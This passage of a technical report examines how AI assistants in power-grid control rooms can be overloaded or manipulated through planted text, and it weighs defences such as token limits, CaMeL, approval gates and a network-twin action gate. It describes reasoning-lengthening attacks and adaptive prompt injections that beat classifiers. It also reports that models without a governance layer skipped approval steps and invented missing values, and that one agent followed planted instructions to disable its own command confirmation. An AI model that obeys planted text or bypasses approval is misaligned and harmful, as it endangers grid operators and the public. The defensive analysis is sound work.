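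The operator could reserve two slots for long studies and exempt them from the 45-second limit. Those slots could handle one two-minute study every minute, but reserving them would raise the load on the other eight to 90% during the attack. In practice, queues build up well before 100% because requests arrive in bursts. It is often better to release the model's slot while separate study software does the calculation, so that the cut-off applies only to the model's own time.

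### Planted documents that make the model reason for longer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Applications often hide this text from the user, but the model still takes time to write it and the provider still charges for it. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) lengthened the reasoning by planting an unrelated multi-step problem in a document that the model consulted. The model worked through the problem and then answered the user's question, usually as accurately as before. This is indirect prompt injection used for denial of service, because an outsider plants the text that creates the load and an honest user sends the request.

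The researchers tested nine models on 100 questions from each of two sets and on 150 longer reasoning problems. Planted text that added about 330 tokens to the input increased the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 from about 570 tokens to 7,150 (13-fold) on questions about current facts, and from 160 to 7,440 (46-fold) on questions about short passages. The second multiple is larger mainly because those questions normally need so little reasoning.

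At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the answers about current facts would take 144 seconds instead of 13, close to the increase in the capacity example. A single bulletin could cause this slowdown. If the bulletin concerns a common type of transformer, the assistant might retrieve it for one request in ten, and all of those requests would come from genuine engineers.

Newer models haven't become more resistant to this attack, although some have become much more resistant to planted text that tries to change their actions. Without the attack, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens on the questions about current facts. Under attack, GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. This may be because the planted problem contains no harmful request, so training a model to distrust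 dangerous instructions does little to make it ignore the problem.

Kumar and colleagues also planted problems in files that coding agents read. In the detailed results, reasoning rose by up to 12.7 times, with the largest increase in OpenCode, an open-source agent, running Kimi K2.6. The paper's abstract gives 17 times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reasoning rose only 2.8 times, but the rest of the output more than quadrupled. The agents' programs passed every test, so testing the programs alone would not have revealed the attack. The same could happen to an agent that writes programs for power-flow studies.

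The example operator's separate bulletin reader limits the damage because it reads each bulletin only once, so a problem planted in a bulletin delays only that bulletin, not every request that retrieves it. Tickets still go straight to the main assistant, so a problem planted in a ticket could slow the assistant.

### Attacks typed as ordinary questions

An attacker can also directly type a request that takes a long time to process. For the example assistant, this would require a stolen login or a dishonest employee. If the operator runs a public chatbot on the same server, any customer could do it.

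In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at length. The training used the internals of an open-weight model, but the puzzles worked as ordinary prompts on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Puzzles averaging 60 tokens produced answers averaging about 17,100 tokens, including the reasoning. Problems from a school mathematics competition produced 11,900, so a legitimate but difficult question can cause much of the same load. This also makes the attack hard to filter. In one test, a check of the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the answer caught only 1.6% of the longer puzzles.

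Liu and colleagues then simulated a server that handled one request at a time, with one request in ten malicious. When answers could run to 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server finished 4.28 legitimate requests a minute instead of 8.52. Limiting answers to 4,000 tokens reduced the malicious share of computing time to 27.4%. The legitimate requests were short factual questions, which makes the attack look more effective than it would be against a control room's longer jobs.

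In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of their attack on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. One version needs the target model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the other needs only a limited number of queries. On school mathematics problems, the version with weights raised the average answer length from 424 tokens to 13,346 and the time from 4.7 seconds to 105. The query-only version reached 7,847 tokens. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to about 70% with both, mainly because many answers hit the length limit before they were finished. Users would therefore be more likely to notice this attack than a planted problem that leaves the answer correct.

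Contradictory or incomplete questions can also prolong a model's reasoning. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, removed facts from problems or mixed in facts from other problems, which made answers up to 26.1 times longer. If this also happens with grid documents, two genuine tickets that contradict each other about which line is out of service could slow the assistant even without an attacker.

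The attacks require different kinds of access:

| Source | What the attacker needs | Largest reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A document the tool reads, and queries to the target or a similar model | 46 times the reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | An open model's weights for training, then ordinary prompts | About 640 tokens out for each token in |
| Miao and colleagues, first version | The target model's weights | 31.5 times the answer length |
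| Miao and colleagues, second version | A limited number of queries to the target | 18.5 times the answer length |
| Wang and colleagues | Queries to the target or a small substitute model | 26.1 times the answer length |

The multiples can't be used to rank the attacks because they start from different baselines. The access requirements are more useful for judging a particular tool. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that research on general-purpose language models relied heavily on attacks that need the model's weights. These attacks are hard to use directly against a commercial cloud model, but if the operator runs an open-weight model on its own premises, the attacker can download the same weights. Cloud models aren't safe either, because most of the attacks in the table don't need the target's weights.

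### Agents that keep calling tools

A limit on the length of each answer doesn't limit an agent's total output, because an agent writes many answers during one job. If each step may use up to M tokens and the agent takes n steps, the job can use up to nM tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a malicious MCP server that changed only the text the agent saw and kept requesting further calls before it returned the correct result.

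The researchers tested six models on 464 queries in a simulator. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack raised the average output per query on one set of tasks from 260 tokens to 81,830, which would take about 27 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second. The agent still completed 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. The largest increase was 658-fold, with Mistral Large. These increases occurred despite a limit of 16,384 tokens per step.

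An attacker can make an agent waste work without controlling a connector. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who can alter only the documents, records or error messages that an agent reads. False errors can make the agent retry a failing call repeatedly. A very large record uses tokens when the agent first reads it, and again at every later step if the software keeps it in the model's input. A 10,000-token equipment record that stays there for 12 more steps adds 120,000 tokens of reading. Planted text can also stall an agent by making an action gate reject one draft after another, which a later section covers.

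Zhang and colleagues also write that planted instructions can copy themselves from one agent to another and keep a whole group busy, and that an agent operating a computer can start background programs with no clear end. A grid agent that can run operating-system commands might leave simulations running after it finishes its job, so a limit on tokens alone wouldn't free the computer.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems about attacks through third-party instructions that stay installed in an agent. The figures above show what is possible, but not how often a grid operator should expect it.

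### Refusals, quotas and lost connections

Model makers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with explosives, and some cloud services add filters that block such text. Genuine grid documents can contain similar text, such as a ticket reporting a bomb threat at a substation or a vendor bulletin explaining how an attacker could exploit a flaw in a relay. Someone could also add it to a ticket on purpose. If the assistant summarises all the day's tickets in one request, a refusal triggered by one ticket can block the entire summary.

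If the software summarises each ticket separately, a refusal by the model affects only one ticket. The software then has to show that ticket to an engineer. If it silently skipped the ticket, anyone able to add a comment could hide a crew's warning by making the model refuse to summarise the ticket.

Quotas can stop a cloud tool even when the provider has plenty of computing power. Suppose an assistant normally writes 640 tokens per request and handles 24 requests a minute. It uses about 15,400 tokens a minute, and its contract allows 30,000. If one request in ten grows to 7,220 tokens, as in the test of o1, the total reaches about 31,200 and the provider starts rejecting requests. It may reject an operator's short question about an alarm as readily as the request that caused the problem.

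The risk is greater if several tools share an account. A customer who overloads the utility's public chatbot could use up the quota that the control-room assistant depends on. Separate accounts prevent this, but the utility then cannot move unused capacity between tools.

The price of a slow answer is usually a smaller problem than the delay. Kumar and colleagues put the price of Fable 5's output at $50 per million tokens, so the 3,900 reasoning tokens it used under attack would cost about 20 cents. At the same price, a single query that caught an agent in a long series of tool calls and used 81,830 tokens would cost about $4. The worst outcome for a control room is probably losing access to the tool because a fixed monthly budget has run out.

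Someone can cut off a cloud-based AI tool without attacking the model by flooding the operator's internet connection, even without knowing that the tool uses it. A damaged cable has the same effect. A slow link can be more confusing than a failed one because the software may wait a minute for each reply before it reports an error. The software should time out sooner and tell the user.

### When a storm overloads the tool

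Storms multiply alarms and questions just when operators most want help. Kroposki's figure of 1,000 alarms an hour is about 17 a minute. If the assistant in the capacity example explained each alarm in a separate 15-second request, on top of its usual 24 requests a minute, demand would reach about 102% of capacity. Every request would be legitimate and short, so the 45-second cut-off wouldn't reduce the load.

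Grouping the alarms would help much more. One 30-second request each minute could summarise all 17 alarms and would raise the load only from 60% to 65%. However, the operator would wait up to a minute longer for an explanation, and a group summary could leave out an important alarm. The original alarm list therefore has to stay on the screen.

Demand alone was enough to disrupt DeepSeek's service in January 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that its R1 model attracted far more traffic than expected, and that the company had underestimated how much computing the model's reasoning needed.

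A storm also makes attacks easier, because a little extra load can overwhelm a server already at 95%. It can be hard to tell an attack from heavy storm traffic at the time. Storm requests are mostly of normal length, so a sharp rise in tokens per request would suggest planted text or a malicious user, though contradictory storm reports could also cause a rise. Staff can act before they know the cause, because pausing document searches and other less urgent jobs frees capacity in either case.

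### Limits and their side effects

Miao and colleagues tested several common protections against their query-only attack on a simulated service. They measured how many requests the server was working on at once, where a higher number means a larger backlog:

| Protection | Requests in progress |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack, no protection | 17.4 |
| Limit on answer length | 6.2 |
| Limit on requests per user | 16.4 |
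| Blocking the attacker's internet address | 7.4 |
| Same, when the attacker changes address | 19.3 |
| Detecting repetitive output | 9.1 |
| Detecting excessive reasoning | 6.2 |

The limit on answer length was among the best protections, while the per-user limit gave almost none. Per-user limits would probably be even less useful against planted documents, because the slow requests would come from legitimate engineers. Blocking those engineers' addresses would deny them the tool, which is what the attacker wants.

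**Token and time limits** should therefore come first, with different values for different jobs. An alarm explanation might get 20 seconds and a comparison of outage dates three minutes. The software should set the limit based on the engineer's question and the type of job. If the model set it after reading the documents, planted text could cause it to choose a high limit. Kumar and colleagues make a similar suggestion for deciding how much a model should reason. When a job reaches its limit, the tool should return the finished parts and list what is missing, because an engineer could mistake an incomplete list of overloads for a complete one.

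**Step budgets** extend these limits to agents. In the design by Chen and colleagues, trusted software divides a job into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a token budget that the agent can't renew. Before every call to the model, a gateway checks that the remaining budget covers the most tokens the call could use. Retries of failed subtasks can draw on a shared pool, which also never refills. The software marks a subtask as complete only after checking the result in the underlying business system, so a false success message can't move the job forward.

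In their experiments, the design kept total token use within bounds while ordinary tasks still worked. But it is better suited to jobs the operator can describe in advance, such as preparing a routine outage, than to an engineer's unusual question. An attacked job may also run out of budget and stop before it finishes, though that is much better than letting it delay everyone else.

**Per-source quotas** limit how many tickets or tokens one contractor, supplier or connector can make the tool process. They work best if the software records the source of each document as well as the person who asked the question. Staff could then remove a bulletin if most of the slow requests used it. The drawback is that quotas can block genuine reports. A contractor repairing storm damage may file more tickets in a day than in a normal month, and an attacker with that contractor's login could use up the quota.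 The system should hold tickets over the limit for a person to review, and never discard them.

**A reserved queue** keeps some slots for control-room operators. If three of the ten slots in the capacity example were reserved, an attack through the ticket portal couldn't fill those three. On a normal day, they might sit idle while other staff waited. The queue also offers little protection if the operators' own requests retrieve a planted problem, so for those requests the tool should read only alarms and approved procedures. That would make it less helpful for questions about a contractor's work.

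Spending alarms should warn staff about unusual token use per job and per hour, because staff would notice an attack too late from a monthly total. The alarms shouldn't automatically switch off a control-room tool, because a storm can also trigger them. A hard limit makes more sense for a public chatbot or an agent that runs overnight.

Filters for planted text are a weak protection against overload. Kumar and colleagues tested three such products, and none flagged their attack. Having another model remove irrelevant text worked against planted problems written to fit the document, but it also removed useful information and roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. Against general-purpose problems, it did not stop the extra reasoning, and accuracy fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking, which stays relevant to the task but goes on too long, from drift, in which the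 model falls into loops and may never stop. Detectors of repetitive output can recognise loops, but long, coherent reasoning is hard to distinguish from legitimate work on a difficult problem.

A smaller local model can take over when the cloud link fails or the quota runs out. It usually answers faster but makes more mistakes, and it may follow planted text more often. Smaller models don't necessarily resist overload better. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the attack with access to the model's weights lengthened answers to mathematics problems by a factor of 31.5 on a model with 7 billion parameters, but only about 3.3 on one with 32 billion. The backup should therefore do a few simple jobs, such as grouping alarms and finding procedures, and leave outage studies to engineers until the main tool returns. The screen should show which model is answering, because an operator who trusts the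 main assistant's summaries may have less reason to trust the backup's.

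## Limiting what the model can do without approval

Token and time limits keep a manipulated assistant from tying up its server, but they don't stop it from drafting a dangerous switching request. An operator can try to make the model ignore planted instructions, or assume that it will sometimes obey them and restrict what happens when it does. The operator can do both, but should know which one it is relying on, because the evidence for them is very different.

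### Making the model ignore planted text

Besides marking untrusted content, developers can repeat the user's request after the document, or train the model on many examples of planted instructions until it ignores them. They can also add an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads each document before the main model does and flags anything that looks like an attack.

These methods are easy to add, and their published results used to look excellent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those reports mostly relied on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt instead. In one method, a program wrote an attack, scored the result, kept the most promising versions and varied them again.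 The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The program's results against the prompt injection defences included these:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify inputs | Above 90% |
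| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. A utility that tested the defences only with fixed attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. Many of the successful texts presented the harmful step as something the user's task required, so they read like genuine work rules rather than hostile instructions.

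The program had advantages that a contractor filing tickets would lack, including plenty of computing power and a confidence score after every try when it attacked the classifiers. But the people in the contest had only limited feedback, and on a selected subset of scenarios, they together succeeded in all of them while the program succeeded in 69%.

Two months later, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gave a structural reason to expect such results. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending their own command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. There is no way to enforce that separation inside a language model, so prompt injection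 may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. The post still recommends marking because it makes attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. It also suggests that a language model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Models have improved a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

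These gains don't refute the NCSC. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. Operators who run small open-weight models may not benefit at all. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 such models without any defence, and attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time. In the two model families it compared by size, the larger models were easier to attack.

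### Why a good classifier still produces mostly false alarms

Suppose an operator's tools read 10,000 documents a day and one of them is malicious. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless documents. Even if it always caught the malicious one, only about one alert in 101 would be real. At three minutes per alert, staff would spend about five hours a day on them, and would probably soon start dismissing alerts without reading them. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

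Automatically blocking flagged documents saves this work but removes 100 genuine documents a day, one of which could be a crew's warning. It is better to send flagged documents to a more restricted session, where a false alarm causes some inconvenience and a missed attack can do less damage.

False-alarm rates in published tests are often higher than 1%. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that repeats a step with cleaned-up versions of the outside text and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. It let no attacks through in the main tests, but it raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of ordinary tasks, or two to five of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. At 500 requests a night, those rates would mean 10 to 26 false alarms. After an alarm, the defence removes the text that looks like an instruction and lets the agent continue. This is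 less disruptive than stopping the job, but on the grid the removed text might be the crew's request to keep a line in service.

A classifier can also disrupt ordinary tasks and still fail to stop many attacks. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentVisor* that Protect AI's classifier cut an agent's success on ordinary tasks from 85% to 40%. This is one of the classifiers that adaptive attacks defeated more than 90% of the time.

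### Giving the model less power

The NCSC post compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. It recommends that a model that reads text from someone should have only that person's privileges, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A contractor can file a ticket but can't query the network model, so a session that reads the ticket shouldn't be able to query the network model either.

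Applied strictly, this rule would make the example assistant useless, because its job is to turn contractors' tickets into switching requests. But the rule still shows which permissions need a justification. The assistant needs to run a study for a named outage, but it doesn't need to export the network model, change a line's limits or edit someone else's ticket, so those functions shouldn't be on its tool list.

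Restricting an agent to a list of named tools gives little protection if one of those tools can run any command. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for such agents that monitors activity in the operating system. However the attacker words the planted text, the agent still has to open a file or a network connection to carry it out. The defence stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and agents still completed about 97% of their tasks. This is a useful backstop, but a grid tool would be safer if the agent couldn't run arbitrary commands.

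### CaMeL and the separation of reading from acting

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits the agent in two. For the example assistant, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the engineer's request but no tickets. It writes a short program, such as "fetch Thursday's tickets, extract the line and time from each, run a study, draft a request".
2. A second model reads the tickets and returns the values the program asks for. It can't call tools.
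3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where every value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those origins against a policy, which might forbid sending anything from the network model to an outside address.

Text in a ticket can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the ticket. But planted text could still make the reading model return a false value, such as that the crew has withdrawn its warning about the second line. The program would then run as written, using that false value. To prevent this, the policy would have to require that line status come from the outage schedule, never from a ticket.

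Xu and colleagues compared CaMeL with other designs on their 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each design faced 13,935 attacks:

| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent: the agent's model writes a list of permissions | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
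| CapLite: fixed rules set the permissions | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, and 17 of the 20 that succeeded were on a single model. But agents completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as they did without a defence, largely because small models often can't write a program that runs. One model failed to do so in 68% of episodes. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens, so an operator would need more server capacity to avoid the overload problems described in the previous section.

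Larger models should do better, since CaMeL's designers tested it mainly on those. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a much easier test, in which CaMeL blocked every attack and an 8-billion-parameter model still summarised nine of ten clean web pages properly. The test was easier because the plan didn't depend on what the pages contained, whereas an outage plan usually depends on what the tickets contain. Kashyap and colleagues point out that CaMeL replaces the software that runs an agent's tool calls, so a utility couldn't simply add it to a product it had already bought.

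Progent's results are a reason not to let the model set its own limits. An operator knows in advance what an outage assistant is for, so engineers can write its list of permitted actions once and review it like any other control setting.

Xu and colleagues' CapLite restricts the agent more than a fixed list of tools does. The agent has to commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text, and the recipient or object of each action has to appear in the user's request. If an engineer names only line 2, the agent can't switch line 3. But an engineer who asks for "tomorrow's outages" names no lines, so CapLite would have to ask about each line. CapLite also doesn't protect the text of the final answer.

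Other designs give up less usefulness. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), separate workers read outside content and pass back only values in a fixed format, much like the example operator's bulletin reader. This separation alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%. The complete system cut it to 0.78%, and agents completed slightly more ordinary tasks than without the system. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets one agent explore untrusted material and send short hints to another that acts, but it offers no formal guarantee. The exploring agent could still tell the acting agent, in a few words, that a warning no longer applies.

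Formal guarantees are possible for some of these designs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an agent as secure if planted text can't make it leak anything that a simpler reference agent wouldn't leak. Such a guarantee would be a strong assurance of confidentiality, but it wouldn't ensure that a summary mentions every warning.

Ying and colleagues add a second model as a checker, which receives the user's request and the proposed tool call but not the untrusted text. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.65%, though only against handwritten attacks. Such a checker would probably miss the planted ticket, because drafting an outage for the second line looks consistent with a request to prepare the day's outages.

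### A governance layer for the Greek grid

The most detailed test of these ideas on a transmission grid comes from Mylonas and colleagues, who put what they call a governance layer between a language model and a network twin of the Greek transmission system. The twin has 35 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect) and 46 lines, and uses historical measurements. The model can only request a tool or give a final answer. The layer enforces four rules:

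1. Only the nine tools on a fixed list can run.
2. No request can exceed a set number of steps, normally five.
3. No tool with side effects can run until the operator approves it.
4. Every number in the results shown to the operator comes from the underlying software or the validated request, never from the model.

For the third rule, the layer suspends the proposed call and creates a single-use approval token, which is unrelated to the tokens that a model reads. The token is valid for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs, and normally expires after five minutes. If someone changes the line number or reuses the token, the layer blocks the call. The operator approves with a button on the dashboard, so a claim in the conversation that a manager has agreed has no effect.

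For the fourth rule, the model receives each result as a labelled fact, such as F1, and writes the label in its answer. The layer then fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results instead.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including eight in which a supporting service failed and 14 adversarial ones. The adversarial tasks cover 12 families:

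- planted instructions in the operator's request
- planted instructions in equipment descriptions
- attempts to extract the system's instructions
- pressure to use a forbidden tool
- harmful values hidden in valid fields
- false claims of authority to get past approval
- reuse of an old permit
- pressure to invent missing data
- measurements that aren't numbers
- implausible measurements
- an unreliable tool
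- attempts to exhaust the step limit

Each of four models with 12 to 35 billion parameters ran every task three times. The rules held in all 1,416 runs. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds to answers that took about two seconds with a single user.

When the researchers removed the layer from one model, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. Twelve of the 15 tasks behind those runs were ordinary requests for a study or forecast, and the system had no approval step without the layer, so this isn't a 100% attack success rate. The result does show that the operator can't count on the model to stop and ask. More worryingly, the same model without the layer invented values in all 30 runs where the data didn't exist, whereas with the layer it never gave the operator an invented number.

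The evidence is stronger for some families than for others. Most of the attacks arrived through the operator's own requests, which vetted staff would type in a real control room. Only one task, accounting for 12 of the 1,416 runs, planted instructions in data that a tool returned. No run used tickets or vendor bulletins. A better reason than these results to expect the rules to hold against other wordings is that ordinary code enforces them without interpreting the planted text. That argument depends on the code having no flaws, and Mylonas and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't tamper with it.

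The step limit counts steps, not seconds, so the system still needs separate timeouts against planted problems that lengthen the model's reasoning.

### When the rules hold but the answer is wrong

In a longer campaign of 590 runs on one model, the rules again held every time, but 33 runs still failed their task:

| Kind of task | Successful runs | What went wrong in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about measurements and forecasts | 92 of 100 | Mostly the wrong data series or date |
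| Notifications | 49 of 50 | Wrong number of notifications |
| Network layout | 40 of 40 | |
| Power-flow studies | 57 of 60 | Wrong hour |
| Jobs with several steps | 53 of 60 | Answers listed the wrong table names |
| Actions that need approval | 57 of 60 | Proposal named one line instead of two |
| Invalid requests | 58 of 60 | Unreadable output from the model |
| Missing data | 47 of 50 | Model reported a gap without checking |
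| Failed services | 40 of 40 | |
| Adversarial tasks | 64 of 70 | Mostly refusals or irrelevant answers |

When services failed, every run ended with a clear error message instead of a guess, which is encouraging. The power-flow failures would be harder for an operator to notice, because a study of the wrong hour still gives correctly calculated numbers that all pass the fourth rule. The layer prints the data source and time beside each result, but an operator can catch the mistake only by reading that line.

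The layer doesn't check the words around the numbers either. If the Greek system read tickets, a planted comment could make it leave out the crew's warning without breaking any of the four rules. The model's own resistance to planted text, though limited, therefore matters more for tools that only summarise. Operators should rely mainly on the restrictions outside the model for tools that act.

Mylonas and colleagues also replaced the language model with a simple program that matched requests to tools in a fixed way. It completed 77% of the ordinary analysis tasks, compared with 92.5% for the model, and the four rules still held. The program couldn't handle jobs with several steps, but one like it would be enough for most routine questions, and planted text couldn't give it new instructions.

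### Approval that means something

In the Greek tests, a script acted as the operator and approved what the system proposed, so the tests can't show whether a person would have noticed that three proposals named one line instead of two. Losing two lines together can cause overloads that losing either one alone wouldn't. An operator who approved the one-line study and took its result as the answer could miss those overloads.

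People also check less carefully when a tool is usually right. An engineer who reviews 60 drafts a day reviews about 15,000 in a working year, and perhaps one of them is an attack. This approval fatigue resembles the false-alarm problem, except that the engineer gets used to approving drafts instead of dismissing alarms.

The most useful remedy is to require approval less often. The Greek system requires it for line-outage simulations, which don't change anything on the real grid. Control room staff who run such studies all day would learn to click through the prompts. Only steps with consequences outside the tool, such as submitting a switching request, should need approval. Software should reject drafts with obvious faults, like a line that isn't in the work order, before they reach a person. The grid operator also has to give reviewers enough time, because an engineer with 60 drafts and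 two hours has two minutes for each.

The agent must not be able to change the system that approves its actions. Kashyap and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot in which the agent followed planted instructions to edit a settings file. The edit turned off the requirement that users confirm commands, and the agent then ran the attacker's command. In a control room, approvals should run under a separate account, with settings the agent can't change.

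The screen matters as much as the button. A yes-or-no prompt under the model's own explanation, like those in the SEA-IT mock-up, asks the operator to judge a proposal using only the account that an attacker may have altered. For the planted ticket, a useful screen would take its information from elsewhere:

| What the screen shows | Where it comes from | What the engineer would see |
|---|---|---|
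| The exact action | The tool call itself | Open line 2 on Thursday |
| What the engineer asked for | The original request | Prepare Thursday's outages |
| Related equipment | SCADA and the outage schedule | Line 1 is out of service until Friday |
| Every ticket that mentions either line, with its author | A search of the ticket system | The crew's warning and the contractor's request |
| Conditions used in the study | The study software's log | Line 1 assumed in service |

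Any of the last three rows could expose the attack. The model's explanation can appear below them, labelled as the model's. The screen should put conflicts at the top, because an engineer in a hurry may not compare five rows. It also shouldn't preselect "approve".

An approval can also go out of date. Five minutes is a reasonable limit for a study, but another line could trip within that time and make a switching step dangerous. The permit for a switching step should therefore become invalid as soon as the relevant part of the grid changes. The engineer also can't work out from a list of line statuses how power will flow once a breaker opens, so software has to calculate that before the engineer is asked to approve the step.

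## Checking each proposed action against a model of the grid

On the night of November 4, 2006, dispatchers at the German transmission company E.ON Netz carried out a valid switching step without calculating its effect. A line to the neighbouring company RWE was close to its limit, so they joined two busbars, the heavy conductors that connect lines inside a substation, expecting to lower the line's current by about 80 amperes. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators. The line disconnected automatically two seconds later, other lines overloaded in turn, and the European grid split into three parts. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* says that more than 15 million households lost power, and names the lack of a numerical check on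 the evening's switching as a root cause.

The dispatchers were trained people acting in good faith. A language model that follows a planted instruction can write an equally well-formed order, and software that checks only the format will accept it. An action gate can do the missing calculation for every order. It first tests the order on a network twin, a software model of the grid, and releases it only if the predicted result stays within limits.

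### The release rule and the power-flow equations

TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy built, accepts four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut off some load, or do nothing. Its release rule can be written as:

G(s, a) = 1 if a is well formed and T(s, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise.

Here s is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed action, T(s, a) is the state the twin predicts after the action, and S is the set of safe states. A state is safe if the grid is still connected, no line carries more than its rating, every generator is within its range, and the load cut off stays below fixed totals. If G is 0, the action does not reach the equipment, and the operator gets a list of the limits it would have broken.

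The twin predicts flows with the DC power-flow equations, which, despite their name, describe an alternating-current (AC) grid in simplified form. Each bus has a voltage angle θ, which measures how far its voltage runs ahead of or behind the others in the cycle. The power on the line from bus i to bus j is (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The power fed in at each bus must equal the sum of the flows leaving it, which gives one linear equation per bus. A computer can solve them all in a single step.

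Suppose a power plant sends 300 megawatts to a town over two lines with reactances of 0.1 and 0.2. Both lines have the same angle difference, so the first carries 200 megawatts and the second carries 100. If an agent proposes to open the first line, the twin calculates that the second would carry all 300 megawatts. The gate rejects the step if the second line is rated at 250 megawatts.

In the planted-ticket example, the first line is already out of service, so opening the second would cut off the town. The gate would reject that draft however the attacker had worded the ticket, provided it takes the first line's status from SCADA. If it reused the conditions from the assistant's study, in which the planted text had put the first line back in service, it would miss the problem too.

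The DC equations are fast because they assume that lines have no resistance, that every voltage is at its nominal value, and that angle differences are small. According to *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025), they are often inaccurate when voltage drops are larger. They also leave out reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but supports the voltage and uses line capacity. *The Risk of Cascading Failures in Electrical Grids* (2021) finds that various lines carry more power in the full AC model than in the DC model, so a line that the twin calculates to be just under its rating may actually be over it.

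### A test with random proposals

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus case, a small standard grid with five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). There were 1,000 trials, half of them under attack, and each one sent the same proposal through four kinds of check:

| Check | Unsafe actions released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format of the command | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
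| Gate with network twin | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was well formed. The text filter blocked attacks that contained one of four markers but missed those that used disguised wording or a tampered procedure. Judging by the totals, the trials without an attack also included 40 unsafe proposals, which represented ordinary mistakes by an agent. The filter released all of them because there was no hostile text. The gate stopped these too, and it let through every safe action.

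This test did not use a language model. The proposals came from a random source that Rafy had set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, so the 421 out of 500 reflects that setting, not how often an attack would succeed. The same DC model, with the same ratings, decided both which actions counted as unsafe and which ones the gate released. The zero therefore confirms that the program applies its own rule correctly, but it can't show whether the rule keeps a real grid safe.

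### When the twin is wrong

A second experiment is more informative, because in it the gate kept its original model while the true grid differed from it. The table gives the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate released:

| Error in the twin | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True line ratings lower than modelled | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Loads wrong by up to this much, in either direction | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

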